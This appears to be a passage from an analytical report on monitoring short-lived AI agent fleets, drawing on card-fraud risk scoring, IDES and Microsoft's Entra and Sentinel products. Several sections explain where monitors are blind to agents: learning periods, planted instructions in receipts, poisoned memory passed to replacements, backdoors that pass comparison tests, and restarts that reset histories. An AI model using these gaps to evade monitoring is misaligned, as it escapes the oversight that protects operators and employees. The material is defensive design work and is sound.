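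It is hard to tell from the published fraud rates how well the exemption works. Risk analysis accounted for about 29% of the remote card payments that went through without strong authentication in 2024. The fraud rate by value for these payments was 0.09% in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second, close to the average for all remote card payments. Providers chose these payments because they looked safe, which lowers the fraud rate, but then removed a safeguard from them, which raises it.

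Comparing fraud rates for payments with and without strong authentication can be misleading. Credit transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, which the EBA and ECB attribute to providers applying it to larger or riskier payments. To measure the effect of authentication, a provider would have to skip it at random for some payments with similar risk scores.

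The rule still applies, although a replacement for the wider payments law is close. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation in late October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. The lawyers Zammit and Savona report that the compromise text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions, including the one for risk analysis.

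The new regulation would also require a payment provider to refund a customer in full when a criminal poses as that provider, as long as the customer promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police. Because the provider sets the threshold and would bear more of the loss from missed fraud, it would have a reason to ask for confirmation at lower scores.

### Judging a detector by the cards investigators check

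A fraud rate measures how much fraud the whole system lets through, but to improve the detector, a team also needs to know whether its investigators are looking at the right cases. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) argued in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that most research tested detectors under conditions that no real fraud team works under. Researchers commonly assumed that someone would quickly label every payment as fraudulent or genuine, and they used measures that averaged performance over all possible thresholds.

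With an industrial partner, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described a more realistic routine. Fixed rules block some payments outright. A statistical model scores the payments that remain, and investigators check the riskiest cards by calling their owners. Since investigators can check only a few cards a day, the researchers judged a detector by its precision among the k cards it ranked highest, where k is the number investigators can check:

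card precision at k = fraudulent cards among the top k / k

They counted cards instead of payments because an investigator can check all of a card's recent payments with one call. Five alerts about the same stolen card would help the investigator find only one stolen card.

This measure can reverse the order of two detectors. Suppose investigators check 100 cards a day. One detector puts 30 stolen cards in its top 100, while another puts 20 there but ranks the next million cards better. The second may have the higher AUROC, but investigators using it would find ten fewer stolen cards a day.

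Investigators' calls produce labels quickly, but only for the cards they check. For all other cards, teams wait for customers to notice and dispute a payment, and after a certain time they assume that undisputed payments were genuine. Fraud that nobody notices therefore enters the training data as normal behaviour. Teams can look for such cases by sampling payments below the alert threshold.

The two streams also contain different mixtures of payments. Investigators' labels are recent, and they include a high share of frauds because the detector picked suspicious cards. The late labels are far more numerous and cover ordinary spending, but their frauds reflect older criminal behaviour. If a team combines both streams in one training set, the model learns mostly from the late labels.

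Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on investigators' labels and another on labels that arrived late, then averaged the two probabilities. They tested this on more than 75 million card payments made over three years. The combination found more fraudulent cards among those it ranked highest than a single classifier trained on both kinds of label. This suggests that a small number of fresh labels should get more weight than their share of the data, at least where criminals keep changing their methods. However, the result came from a setting with a steady supply of confirmed frauds.

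### Scoring a customer with no history

Article 18 also requires a provider to take into account the customer's previous spending, but a new customer has none, and the article sets no minimum length for this history. A customer with no spending pattern can easily pass the article's test for abnormal spending. If the software treated "nothing abnormal found" as a sign of safety, it could rate new customers as the safest of all. The provider has to treat the history as missing and use other evidence.

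Suppose a student opens an account on Monday, buys two meals for €12 and €15, and on Thursday tries to pay €600 for a flight. The flight looks extreme compared with two meals, but even a pair of shoes would. The issuer can instead compare the payment with a segment average, such as the spending of other students with the same type of card. If one in 50 of their payments exceeds €500, the flight is unusual but not very alarming. As the student makes more payments, the issuer can give more weight to the student's own record and use peer group analysis to keep comparing the student with customers who spend in similar ways.

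The account application may include the customer's age, income and address, which help the issuer choose a segment. It also provides evidence of whether a criminal opened the account in somebody else's name. If one did, the account has no genuine behaviour to compare payments with, and each fraudulent payment makes the next one look more normal. The issuer therefore needs to check the applicant's identity before it starts learning from the account.

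Lower spending limits also help because they reduce the damage when the estimate of p is wrong, though they do not improve the estimate itself. In the earlier example, the issuer could approve a €20 payment unless the probability of fraud was above 5%, compared with 0.6% for a €180 payment, so a rough score is good enough for the smaller payment. Limits on single payments are not sufficient, because a thief can make many small ones. The EU exemptions for low-value payments therefore also depend on the number of payments or their cumulative value.

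Finally, the issuer can ask new customers to confirm payments more often. Confirming takes the customer a few seconds and immediately gives the issuer a label for the payment, genuine or fraudulent. Under EU exemptions for recurring payments and trusted payees, a customer who has authenticated once need not do so every time. But the EBA and ECB found that credit transfers to trusted payees had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers overall, so an earlier confirmation does not prove that later payments are safe.

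A customer who is new to one bank may have a record at another. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud*, an industry opinion piece, says the new regulation will require providers to exchange pseudonymised data about known or suspected fraud. These data could reveal that a new customer's payee has received stolen money before, but they would not show how the customer normally spends.

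### What agent operators can borrow

The company with 400 agents could copy the graded responses almost directly. Its reviewers would still read the 40 sessions with the highest scores. For the next 200, the software could pause the agent before a payment or deletion and ask the employee who assigned the task to confirm the action. On average, each agent would trigger one such request every two days. The company could also give a new expense agent a low payment limit and raise it as the agent's record grew.

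Asking an employee to confirm an agent's action would probably work less well than asking a cardholder to confirm a purchase. A cardholder knows whether she bought a television, but an employee may not know whether the agent needed to open a fourteenth personnel record. Confirmation can also fail for payments. In 2024, criminals manipulated the payer in 71% of fraudulent credit transfers, and a manipulated payer may confirm the transfer when asked.

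Spending limits also cover less of the danger from agents than from card fraud. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, and the issuer can cap the amount in advance. An agent that sends a customer database to a stranger may do great harm without spending anything. The company would need separate limits on what an agent can read, send and delete, which would be harder to express in money.

Precision among the top-ranked cases is less informative for a small fleet than for a large card issuer. A large issuer may have more stolen cards each day than its investigators can check, so precision measures how well they use their time. If a small fleet has one bad session for every 40 reviews, precision would average only 2.5% even with a perfect ranking, and the company would learn more from the share of bad sessions that reach the top 40.

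The company would have trouble measuring that share because it has so few labels. Even if reviewers recognised every true alert, they would see about 11 in 14 days, spread over 400 agents. Late labels would add little for an individual agent. If harm came to light after 30 days, the company would already have replaced the agent at least twice, and the label would be useful only if the replacements behaved similarly.

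Some harm caused by agents might never be discovered. Cardholders have a reason to read their bank statements, but nobody receives a similar record of the files an agent has copied. Operators can provide some of these records themselves, for instance by sending employees a list of the payments an agent made for them. But if an agent leaks data or makes a subtle error in a record, there may be no victim in a position to complain.

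This gap would also distort a version of the EU rule for agents. The company might let its agents make larger payments without confirmation as long as the fleet's rate of harm over the past 90 days stayed below a limit. The fleet runs 900,000 sessions in 90 days, about 90 of them bad, so the rate would be reasonably stable even though no single agent lasts that long. But card issuers learn of many frauds from customers, independently of their detectors. If the company counted only the harm its own monitor found, a monitor that missed more would make the fleet look safer, and the company would give the agents more freedom.

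## How intrusion and account monitoring treat users with little history

When a new employee starts work, her company's security team has no past behaviour to compare hers with, much like a bank with a new customer. Security teams often wait until she has built up a record. Waiting does little harm when employees stay for years, but an agent that lasts 14 days may be gone before it has one.

### Profiles in Denning's model

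Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection gives each user a profile, or individual baseline. The research institute SRI International turned the model into a working monitor called IDES. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes how the monitor tracked the users of a shared computer at the institute.

IDES calculated 25 measures for each user's session, including the number of errors, the commands used and the hours of activity. Some measures were categories, such as the choice of text editor, and IDES scored each category by its rarity:

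rarity = −ln(share of the user's past uses)

An editor that made up half of a user's past uses scored 0.7, and one that made up 1% scored 4.6. An editor that the user had never opened got a fixed score of about 6.9, as if she used it one time in 1,000. If she has opened an editor only three times, her history is too short to support such a low estimate.

IDES then compared the whole session with the profile:

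t² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x lists the session's measures and m lists their averages in the profile. C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. If the measures are unrelated, t² is the sum of the squared distances from the averages, in standard deviations. The expense agent's Thursday session, with distances of 4, 1 and 2, would score 16 + 1 + 4 = 21.

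But suppose the agent usually touches more folders when it reads more records, with a correlation of 0.8. On Thursday it read far more records than usual but touched hardly any extra folders. The correlation makes that combination more unusual, so the score rises to about 33. Adding up separate distances would not take the correlation into account.

The test needs a lot of history. With 25 measures, C contains 325 distinct values, and calculating its inverse requires at least 26 sessions. The expense agent would run its 26th session on its second day, but it would complete only 350 sessions in total, barely more than the 325 values to estimate.

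IDES raised an alert when t² fell outside the range expected for 95% of sessions. Even with perfect profiles, it would flag about 5% of harmless sessions. In the invented fleet, that is 500 false alerts a day, while reviewers can read 40 a day. Lunt and colleagues planned to let administrators adjust this threshold.

Old behaviour also faded slowly from the profile, losing half its weight every 50 days. If the company kept one such profile for an agent through many updates, the current version's sessions would make up less than a fifth of it by the time the next update arrived.

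### Before a profile exists

If IDES had no profile for a user, it flagged whatever the user did. In the invented fleet, about 29 new agents start each day, and they run just over 700 sessions in their first 24 hours. Flagging all these sessions would take almost 18 times the review budget.

The same rule could apply to established users, because IDES kept separate profiles for weekdays and weekends. An employee with months of weekday sessions had no weekend profile when she first worked on a Saturday. Lunt and colleagues warn that dividing a user's record too finely leaves less data for each profile, so each takes longer to become reliable. If the company kept a separate month-end profile for each expense agent, about half of these profiles would never be filled, because the agents would be replaced before working through a month-end.

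An administrator could avoid flagging everything a new user did by assigning a default profile, such as the profile of a group the user belonged to. IDES used the default during a training period, until the user's own profile contained enough activity to be meaningful. The administrator set the length of this period based on how often the user was active. Basing the period on activity suits agents better than using a fixed number of days, since one agent may run 25 sessions a day and another may run one a week.

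IDES went on comparing users with their groups after the training period ended. One reason was that somebody who has always abused their access looks normal when compared with their own past. Lunt and colleagues also had in mind people who logged in too rarely to build up a reliable profile, and people so erratic that almost nothing they did would stand out. (How to combine an agent's record with its group's is a statistical question in its own right.)

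A monitor may also learn an attack as normal behaviour during its training period. IDES added all of a user's activity to the profile, including activity it had flagged. If an administrator later decided that a flagged session was an intrusion, they could restore the previous day's profile. But an expense agent that has followed a planted instruction since its first session has no clean profile to restore.

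Lunt and colleagues were also adding fixed rules that needed no profile, such as treating more than three failed logins within five minutes as an attempted break-in.

### Learning periods in current products

Commercial monitors still use training periods, which vendors usually call learning periods. Microsoft documents several, including two in Entra ID Protection, which looks for stolen accounts, and one in Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors the use of online software.

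| Detection | What it looks for | Learning period for a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical travel (Entra) | Sign-ins from two distant places, where at least one may be unusual for the user | 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first |
| Unfamiliar sign-in properties (Entra) | A device, browser, location or network that is new for the user | At least 5 days |
| Impossible travel (Defender) | Activity in two places in less time than the journey would take | 7 days |

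Microsoft turns off its detection for unfamiliar sign-ins until the algorithm has gathered enough information about the user, which can take longer than five days. A user who has been inactive for a long time can go back into this learning period. The learning period for the atypical-travel rule ends at a fixed point, which somebody who logs in twice a day would reach after five days.

Defender has another learning period, which applies to the whole monitor. According to Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*, Defender holds back some anomaly alerts for the first seven days, then compares each session with activity over the past month.

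These periods look like practical judgments rather than optimal values found by measurement. Microsoft uses different limits for two very similar travel detections, and its documentation for them does not give the number of false alarms a longer wait prevents or attacks it misses. An operator therefore has no strong reason to copy any of the numbers.

During this time, the detections also use the records of other people in the organisation. Both travel detections ignore locations that those people use regularly, so a new employee who signs in through the London office should not set off an alert just because the location is new to her.

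### Why learning periods suit people better than agents

Ten logins by an employee usually span several days and perhaps different devices and locations. An agent that signs in for each tool call could make ten logins in a few seconds, all during one task. Those logins would meet a ten-login minimum but give the monitor very little data on how the agent behaves on other tasks.

If an agent in the invented fleet signs in once per session, it would still reach ten logins in less than half a day. It might spend that time on claims from a single department, and the first claims from another department would then look abnormal. A count is useful only if the counted events vary about as much as the agent's future work will.

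Waiting for a fixed number of days causes the opposite problem. Seven days is about 0.6% of a three-year employee's time at a company, but half of an agent's 14-day life. If the company staggers its agents' replacement, about 200 of the 400 are in their first seven days at any time.

| Length of silence | Sessions missed per agent, out of 350 | Agents in the learning period at any time | Fleet-wide detection rate |
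|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 days | 125 | 143 | 51% |
| 7 days | 175 | 200 | 40% |
| 14 days | 350 | 400 | 0% |

The table assumes that the monitor raises no alerts during the learning period, that it catches 80% of bad sessions afterwards, and that bad sessions are equally likely at any age. The first assumption understates how much Defender detects, because Defender holds back only some alerts. The last may overstate detection, because a faulty update can cause trouble in an agent's first few sessions.

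A seven-day silence would also halve false alerts, from about 40 a day to 20. The company could use the 20 spare reviews to check sessions by new agents. But those agents run 5,000 sessions a day, so 20 chosen at random would include a bad one only about once in 500 days. The reviewers would need other evidence to choose which sessions to read.

An update causes a different problem if the agent keeps its account. A monitor that has already finished learning about the account would compare the new version's behaviour with the old version's. Microsoft says its unfamiliar-sign-in detection can start learning again after inactivity, but does not mention a change in the software behind the account. The nearest human equivalent would be a different employee taking over the same login every two weeks.

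The behaviour these products learn is also often irrelevant to agents. For example, an agent running in a data centre does not travel. Defender's impossible-travel detection does not cover non-interactive logins, in which software signs in without a person at the screen. It also suppresses some activity from cloud providers, because their addresses do not indicate a physical location. Entra's check for unfamiliar sign-ins does cover non-interactive logins. Microsoft advises examining the resulting alerts more closely, because an attacker may be reusing a stolen token, a piece of data that proves an earlier sign-in.

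### Comparing a user with peers and the organisation

Microsoft Sentinel, a product that collects and analyses security logs, makes more use of other people's records. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, Sentinel compares an action with the user's own history and with the behaviour of the user's peers and the whole organisation. The results are mostly true-or-false flags, such as whether the user is opening a resource for the first time or whether the user's peers rarely open it.

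Each flag has its own window of past data. Microsoft lists the following windows, in days.

| Behaviour | First time for the user | Uncommon for the user | Uncommon among peers | Uncommon in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action performed, app used or resource accessed | 180 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| Country of connection | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Device used to connect | 30 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
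| Browser or internet provider | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

A few flags for unusual volumes use even shorter windows. Sentinel looks back seven days for a burst of similar operations and five days for an unusual number of deleted devices.

A window sets how far back Sentinel looks, not how long it waits. Sentinel rebuilds the baseline each time it needs one, so a 180-day window for a three-day-old account contains only three days of data. The peer window can still contain the full 180 days.

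Suppose the expense agent opens the payroll folder on its third day. The folder is new to the agent, but so are many others, so its newness is weak evidence that something is wrong. If other expense agents never open the folder, the peer flag is much stronger evidence. The comparison with the organisation would probably not flag this, because payroll staff open the folder every day. The peer comparison is therefore likely to be the most useful of the three for a new agent with a narrow job.

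First-time flags also become more common when agents are replaced often, because each replacement has a new account with no history. Suppose 400 agents each legitimately use 12 folders during their lives. Together they would produce about 340 harmless first-time flags a day for folders alone. If 400 employees each used 12 folders over three years, they would produce only four to five harmless flags a day.

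The ten-day window for uncommon behaviour creates a similar problem for agents that rarely run. An agent that closes the accounts once a month would start every run with an empty window, even if it had done the same job for years.

Some of Sentinel's other information is based on the assumption that accounts belong to people. Sentinel labels an account new for 30 days after its creation, so every agent in the invented fleet would carry the label for its whole life, and the label would not help reviewers tell them apart. Microsoft also estimates how much damage a compromised account could do, partly from the user's position in the organisation chart, and makes no estimate if the account has no manager listed.

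Sentinel covers some accounts used by software. Microsoft describes baselines for human and non-human identities on Amazon's cloud service. One of Sentinel's anomaly rules examines sign-ins by service principals and managed identities, which are accounts that programs use in Microsoft's cloud. These features apply the same comparisons to software, but they do not solve the problem of a short record.

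Sentinel also has machine-learning rules that each focus on a type of activity. Microsoft says they typically train for 7 to 21 days. One trains on 21 days of Azure operations and looks for sequences that are uncommon across the organisation's workspace. A new agent does not need 21 days of its own history, because the model has already learned from other accounts. Another records who created local Windows accounts over the past 14 days and flags anyone else who creates one. If an agent's job includes creating accounts, each replacement for it could set off this rule unless the operator added the replacement to a list of exceptions.

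Alerts may not be useful even when there is plenty of training data. Microsoft discontinued two of Sentinel's anomaly detections in March 2026 because their results were low quality. Both looked for internet addresses that malware generates automatically.

### Entra ID Protection for agents

Entra ID Protection, the Microsoft monitor whose risk levels can lead to automatic blocking, also has a version for agents with accounts on Microsoft's Entra Agent ID platform. Microsoft lists six detections for this version, and only two depend on the agent's own past.

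| Detection | What triggers it | Needs the agent's past? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets a resource it does not usually access | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Yes |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to access something it has no permission to use | No |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whose account may be compromised | No |
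| Threat intelligence | The activity matches known attack patterns | No |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms that someone has compromised the agent | No |

Microsoft's description of the product mentions a baseline of the agent's normal activity but gives no learning period or minimum number of sign-ins. An operator therefore cannot tell whether the detections for unfamiliar resources and sign-in spikes raise no alerts on an agent's first day or compare the agent with a default. This matters a great deal for an agent with a 14-day life. The company could ask Microsoft, or it could create a test agent, have it access an unusual but harmless resource on different days, and record when the first alert appears.

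Even after the baseline exists, harmless changes such as a busy quarter-end or a moved folder can trigger these detections. If the company updates all its expense agents on the same day, one new feature could trigger both detections across the whole group.

The other four detections can work from the first session, though each has a narrow scope. A failed access attempt is fairly good evidence of a problem if the company has given the agent only the permissions it needs, so tight permissions improve monitoring as well as limiting damage. But if the expense agent is allowed to read bank details for legitimate payments, a planted instruction to collect them would not cause a failed attempt.

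The risky-user detection relies on the record of the employee the agent is working for. She may have years of sign-ins, even if her agent started this morning. If an attacker steals her password and signs in from an unfamiliar device, Entra may mark her as risky, and her agent can come under suspicion too. The detection does not help when the employee is genuine and the agent is misbehaving.

The threat-intelligence detection is a form of signature detection, and the last detection records a decision a person has already made. Calling the product six anomaly detectors would therefore overstate how much of an agent's behaviour it learns.

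The detections also track accounts, sign-ins and access to resources, which give less detail than the log of an agent's tool calls. On Thursday, the expense agent read 14 employee records instead of its usual six. If it did this after one sign-in, in a system it uses every day, probably none of the six detections would fire.

All six detections run offline, meaning Entra calculates them after the event, so the expense agent may complete its 40 actions before any alert appears. This lowers L, the loss averted in the cost rule, because a block cannot undo a payment already made. Entra's unfamiliar-sign-in detection for people, by contrast, runs in real time.

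Microsoft gives reviewers two ways to mark a flagged agent as harmless. "Confirm safe" is for false positives and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. Reviewers can use "Dismiss risk" when the system correctly detected the activity but it was benign, and the system can then continue to flag similar cases. If the agent opened a new folder for a legitimate one-off job, dismissing the risk is the better choice, because the same access could be an attack on another occasion.

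### Comparing an action with the task

In October 2026 Microsoft announced another system, Dynamic Agent Risk, which is meant to assess agents continuously while they work. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) reports an example much like the invented one. An expense agent reads an outside document containing a malicious instruction, then tries to do something unrelated to its job. The system would detect this as a risk.

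The planned system would combine information about the agent's identity, the data it uses and the tools it calls. It would also check whether the agent's actions still match the user's intentions and the company's rules, according to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*. This check could work in an agent's first session because it requires information about the agent's task, such as processing expenses, but no record of the agent's past work.

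A monitor that compares an agent's actions with its assigned task doesn't need a long behavioural record, but it does need the task to be clear. A request for the payroll database would look out of place if the task were "Process these 30 claims", but could be justified if it were "Sort out the finance team's problems". Even with a clear task, the monitor might accept a payment for a forged receipt, because the user asked the agent to pay receipts.

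Mynavi News reports that Microsoft's planned controls could let an agent continue reading data but stop it writing, or require human approval for an important action. Both are less drastic than blocking the agent. For the expense agent, the company could hold back payment instructions while the agent went on reading receipts. Like asking a cardholder to confirm a purchase, this would disrupt work little enough to use at lower anomaly scores while the agent's record was short.

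## Deciding what counts as one agent and one history

A company that holds back an agent's payments until the agent has a record needs to know which sessions belong in that record. Suppose an expense agent starts a second copy of itself to clear a backlog, and both copies use the same account. The next day, the company moves both to a new model. The log now holds one history if the company counts accounts, two if it counts copies, and four if it also treats the new model as a fresh start.

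### Five things that could have a history

*How to Count AIs*, a paper on legal liability, has a similar puzzle. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an AI system that starts 17 instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or 17. Its principle is to look for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but it accepts that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. A monitor needs something simpler, which is a group of past sessions that predicts what a harmless new session will look like. There are five obvious ways to group them:

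- by running instance, meaning one copy of the software and model with its own memory and state;
- by the account the agent signs in with;
- by configuration, meaning the model, instructions, tools and permissions;
- by the user the agent acts for;
- by the type of task.

Suppose that 20 of the invented fleet's 400 agents handle expenses and share a configuration. They run 500 sessions a day, 480 to pay new claims and 20 to audit old ones. The company starts a new instance for each session. Across the whole fleet, 2,000 employees each assign five sessions a day.

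| Unit | Sessions in 14 days (invented) | Misbehaviour the monitor could catch | Misbehaviour it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 1 | A change partway through a session | Anything wrong from the first action |
| Account | 350, or 7,000 if all 20 agents share it | A new use of the account | One bad agent among several |
| Configuration | 7,000 | One copy acting unlike the others | A fault in every copy |
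| User | 70 | A theft split among several agents | A bad agent hidden by the user's other activity |
| Task type | 6,720 payments or 280 audits | Actions that do not suit the task | Misuse that follows the usual steps |

One instance's record is too short to establish what is normal, but the monitor can compare the end of a session with its beginning. If the expense agent reads receipts for 20 actions, opens a receipt containing a planted instruction and then starts collecting bank details, the change is visible within the session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes shifts within a session from drift across sessions. Detecting drift requires a baseline that persists between sessions, and according to the survey, current frameworks for deploying agents do not maintain one.

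Accounts are convenient because security logs usually record them already, and Microsoft's agent detections track them. However, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes that user accounts only distinguish one user's activity from another's, so two agents working for the same person can look like one. In a survey of 900 technology leaders by Gravitee, which sells agent management software, only 17% of organisations gave each agent its own identity (*Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents*, 2026). If the 20 expense agents shared an account and nothing else in the log distinguished them, an agent that doubled its reading would raise the account's total by 5%, which a busy afternoon could also do.

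Agents may also share accounts with people. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit, in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity. To find agents on employees' computers, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recommends looking for programs that both connect to a model service and open command shells. A program that does both is probably an agent, while one that only connects to a model service could be an ordinary chat program, and one that only opens command shells could be a developer's script.

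The configuration is the best main unit for the expense agents because it has a large influence on how an agent works, and 20 copies build up a shared history 20 times as fast as one. Comparing the copies can reveal one that reads 14 employee records while the others read six on similar claims, but not a mistake in the shared instructions that makes all 20 read 14.

Memory should count as part of the configuration. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents can improve from one generation to the next by saving what they learn, so that a new agent created from the same configuration inherits it. A planted instruction in the expense agent's memory could pass to its replacement in the same way.

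A user's record continues even when the agents are replaced many times, and it can expose harm that no single agent's record would show. An employee could ask five agents to export a fifth of the customer list each, and only the total under her name would show that she had taken all of it. But agents often use a person's own permissions, as Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) explains, so her record may mix their actions with hers.

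AI tools can also make a user's old baseline wrong. *When the Baseline Changes* (Britton and Harrison, 2026) gives the example of an accounting team that runs PowerShell, a Windows command language. Security staff used to treat this as a reliable sign of a break-in, but accountants now generate code with language models.

The company does not have to choose a single unit. *PersonaAgent* (2026) presents a payment-monitoring system that compares each transaction with the histories of several entities and pools evidence for those that are new or rare. The system improved every reported measure for four existing detectors, and a business metric rose by 9% to 14% in live use. Those gains are for the whole system, and combining histories is only one part of it. Payments may also be easier to group than agents' sessions. Still, the approach suits a fleet in which each history leaves different anomalies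 undetected.

The company could compare each expense agent mainly with the same configuration doing the same type of task. It could then add checks for changes within a session and for totals by account and user. It should combine the results into one ranking, because five separate checks, each with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, could produce up to 200 false alerts a day, but reviewers can read only 40.

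### Why agent histories are short

Some histories are short only because the company files sessions by instance. *How to Count AIs* notes that an instance may exist just long enough to finish one job. Running copies in parallel also shortens each history. If an expense agent divides its 25 daily sessions equally among five long-running copies, each copy has only 70 sessions after 14 days. Filing all the sessions under the agent's configuration gives a single history of 350.

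The company still needs to know which copy did what. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each sub-agent its own identifier, with a verifiable link to the parent that started it. A reviewer could then inspect one copy or add up the work of all of them. The total matters because 17 copies that each read a different seventeenth of a database have together read all of it. Agents commonly call other agents, and 97% of respondents in Gravitee's survey said they run agents that do this.

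Changes to the agent itself are harder to handle, because the old sessions come from an agent that behaved differently. A new model may call tools in another order, and new instructions may give the agent another job. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security officer at the vendor Exabeam also warns that an agent built to retrieve information may later gain the power to start more consequential processes. Months of harmless retrieval are a poor guide to how an agent will use a new permission to make payments.

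A fixed time window can conceal these changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's documented properties from its observed behaviour over a period, such as 30 days. An agent documented as responding within 200 milliseconds might take 220, which could mean that the model has drifted, the servers are busy or somebody has tampered with it. This comparison is useful for a new agent because the documentation exists before the first session. But the agents in the invented fleet receive updates every 14 days, so a 30-day window would always mix behaviour from at least three versions.

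### When to keep, discount or restart a history

The company can avoid this mixing by deciding, each time something changes, what to do with the old record. The rules below are based on judgments about which behaviour each change is likely to affect.

| Change | Rule for the old history |
|---|---|
| Restart or new instance, same configuration and memory | Keep it |
| More copies running in parallel | Keep it and pool the copies |
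| Memory cleared or replaced | Discount it |
| Instructions reworded for the same job | Discount it |
| Instructions for a different job | Start again |
| New model | Start again for the order and number of tool calls; discount the rest |
| New tool | Keep it for the kinds of data used; discount the number of calls; start again for call order and the new tool |
| Wider permissions | Keep it for old resources; start with no record for new ones |
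| Narrower permissions | Start again for permission failures; keep the rest |

The first rule follows *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, which treats a long-lived agent as the same agent after a restart if its core attributes and memory persist. The last rule prevents a predictable batch of false alerts. For example, if the company closes a folder the expense agent used to read, the agent may keep trying to open it, and each attempt will fail.

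Discounting means counting each old session as a fraction w of a new one. If there are n₀ old sessions with an average of m₀, and n₁ new sessions with an average of m₁, the baseline average is:

(w × n₀ × m₀ + n₁ × m₁) / (w × n₀ + n₁)

Suppose an expense agent read six employee records per session over 350 sessions, and after a change in its instructions it legitimately reads nine. With w at 0.2, the 350 old sessions count as 70. After a week and 175 new sessions, the baseline average is 8.1. Without the discount it would be 7.0, and the monitor would still treat ordinary work as somewhat unusual. Discarding the old record would give the correct average of 9, but would leave the monitor with no baseline on the first morning.

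The value of 0.2 is invented, and the company would have to choose its own. It could do this by giving the old and new versions the same test tasks and comparing the results. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* proposes a similar method that uses a fixed set of probing inputs and a hash, or short code, representing the agent's average behaviour. Comparing the averages directly would be more useful here, because a tiny difference can change an ordinary hash completely. If the number of records read barely moves but the order of tool calls changes a lot, the company can keep the history of records read and drop the history of tool-call order.

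Matching results do not prove that the new version is safe. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes backdoors hidden in a model that have no effect until a specific trigger appears, so a model with one would pass the comparison. The survey argues that even after the trigger appears, a monitor could not distinguish the response from intended behaviour without knowing the trigger. This is right about a response that resembles normal work, but it seems too strong if the response is itself odd, such as sending bank details to a stranger.

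An attacker could also exploit restarts. If every edit to an agent's instructions erased its history and began a new learning period, anyone who could edit them could switch off much of the monitoring. The company should therefore restart a history only after an approved change, and treat an unapproved change as a reason for an alert.

The company should also keep the old baseline in case it has to reverse an update. *PersonaAgent* releases its stored histories in numbered versions and can restore the complete previous version if a new one causes problems. The company could similarly link each baseline to a configuration and restore both together.

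### Features that carry over between tasks

A history is more useful after a change of task if the monitor has recorded features that do not depend much on the task. For example, it can record the class of resource an agent opened, such as receipts, payroll data or source code, instead of the particular folder. If the 12 folders that each agent uses fall into three classes, the fleet's harmless first-time flags drop from about 340 a day to about 86. Opening source code would still be new for an expense agent, whichever folder the code was in.

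Permission failures also carry over fairly well from one task to another if the agent has only the permissions it needs, because they should then be rare whether it is paying claims or auditing them. The comparison holds only while the permissions stay the same.

The ratio of writes to reads removes the effect of batch size. If the expense agent reads four files and writes one payment for each claim, the ratio is one to four whether the batch has four claims or eight. The ratio differs between types of work, though, since an audit might involve 30 reads and a single report. An agent that copied a whole database could also have the same ratio as one that copied a page, so the monitor still needs to count the reads, but it should compare the count with those from similar tasks.

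An agent's activity volume and hours mostly reflect the work it is assigned. The Exabeam officer points out that agents may legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds. An agent that runs only when an employee asks is a partial exception. A session at 3 am means somebody made a request then, which is evidence about the employee's account more than about the agent.

Suppose an expense agent reads 30 files in two minutes after being assigned either to check last quarter's hotel claims for duplicates or to pay a batch of taxi claims. With invented averages for the two types of task, the two cases get very different anomaly scores.

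| Baseline | Average files read | Standard deviation | Distance of 30 reads from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits only | 28 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Payments only | 8 | 3 | 7.3 |
| Both together, with 24 payments per audit | 8.8 | 5 | 4.2 |

With this feature alone and a threshold of 6, the separate baselines would trigger an alert for the taxi claims but not for the audit. The combined baseline would give both sessions a score of 4.2 and miss the suspicious one, because a few large audits widen the range of normal behaviour for every payment session.

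Separating the tasks leaves less history for each one. One expense agent performs only about 14 audits in its lifetime, so it would need the audits of the other 19 agents to fill the baseline. The company also has to decide who labels the task. If the agent labels it after reading the receipts, an instruction planted in one of them could cause it to label the session an audit. A label taken from the employee's request, before the agent opens any outside document, would be harder to manipulate.

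### What security teams report

In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published a survey it had commissioned on behavioural monitoring. According to IT Brew, the survey covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since in September it had announced a product that monitors agents for unexpected behaviour (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite*, 2026).

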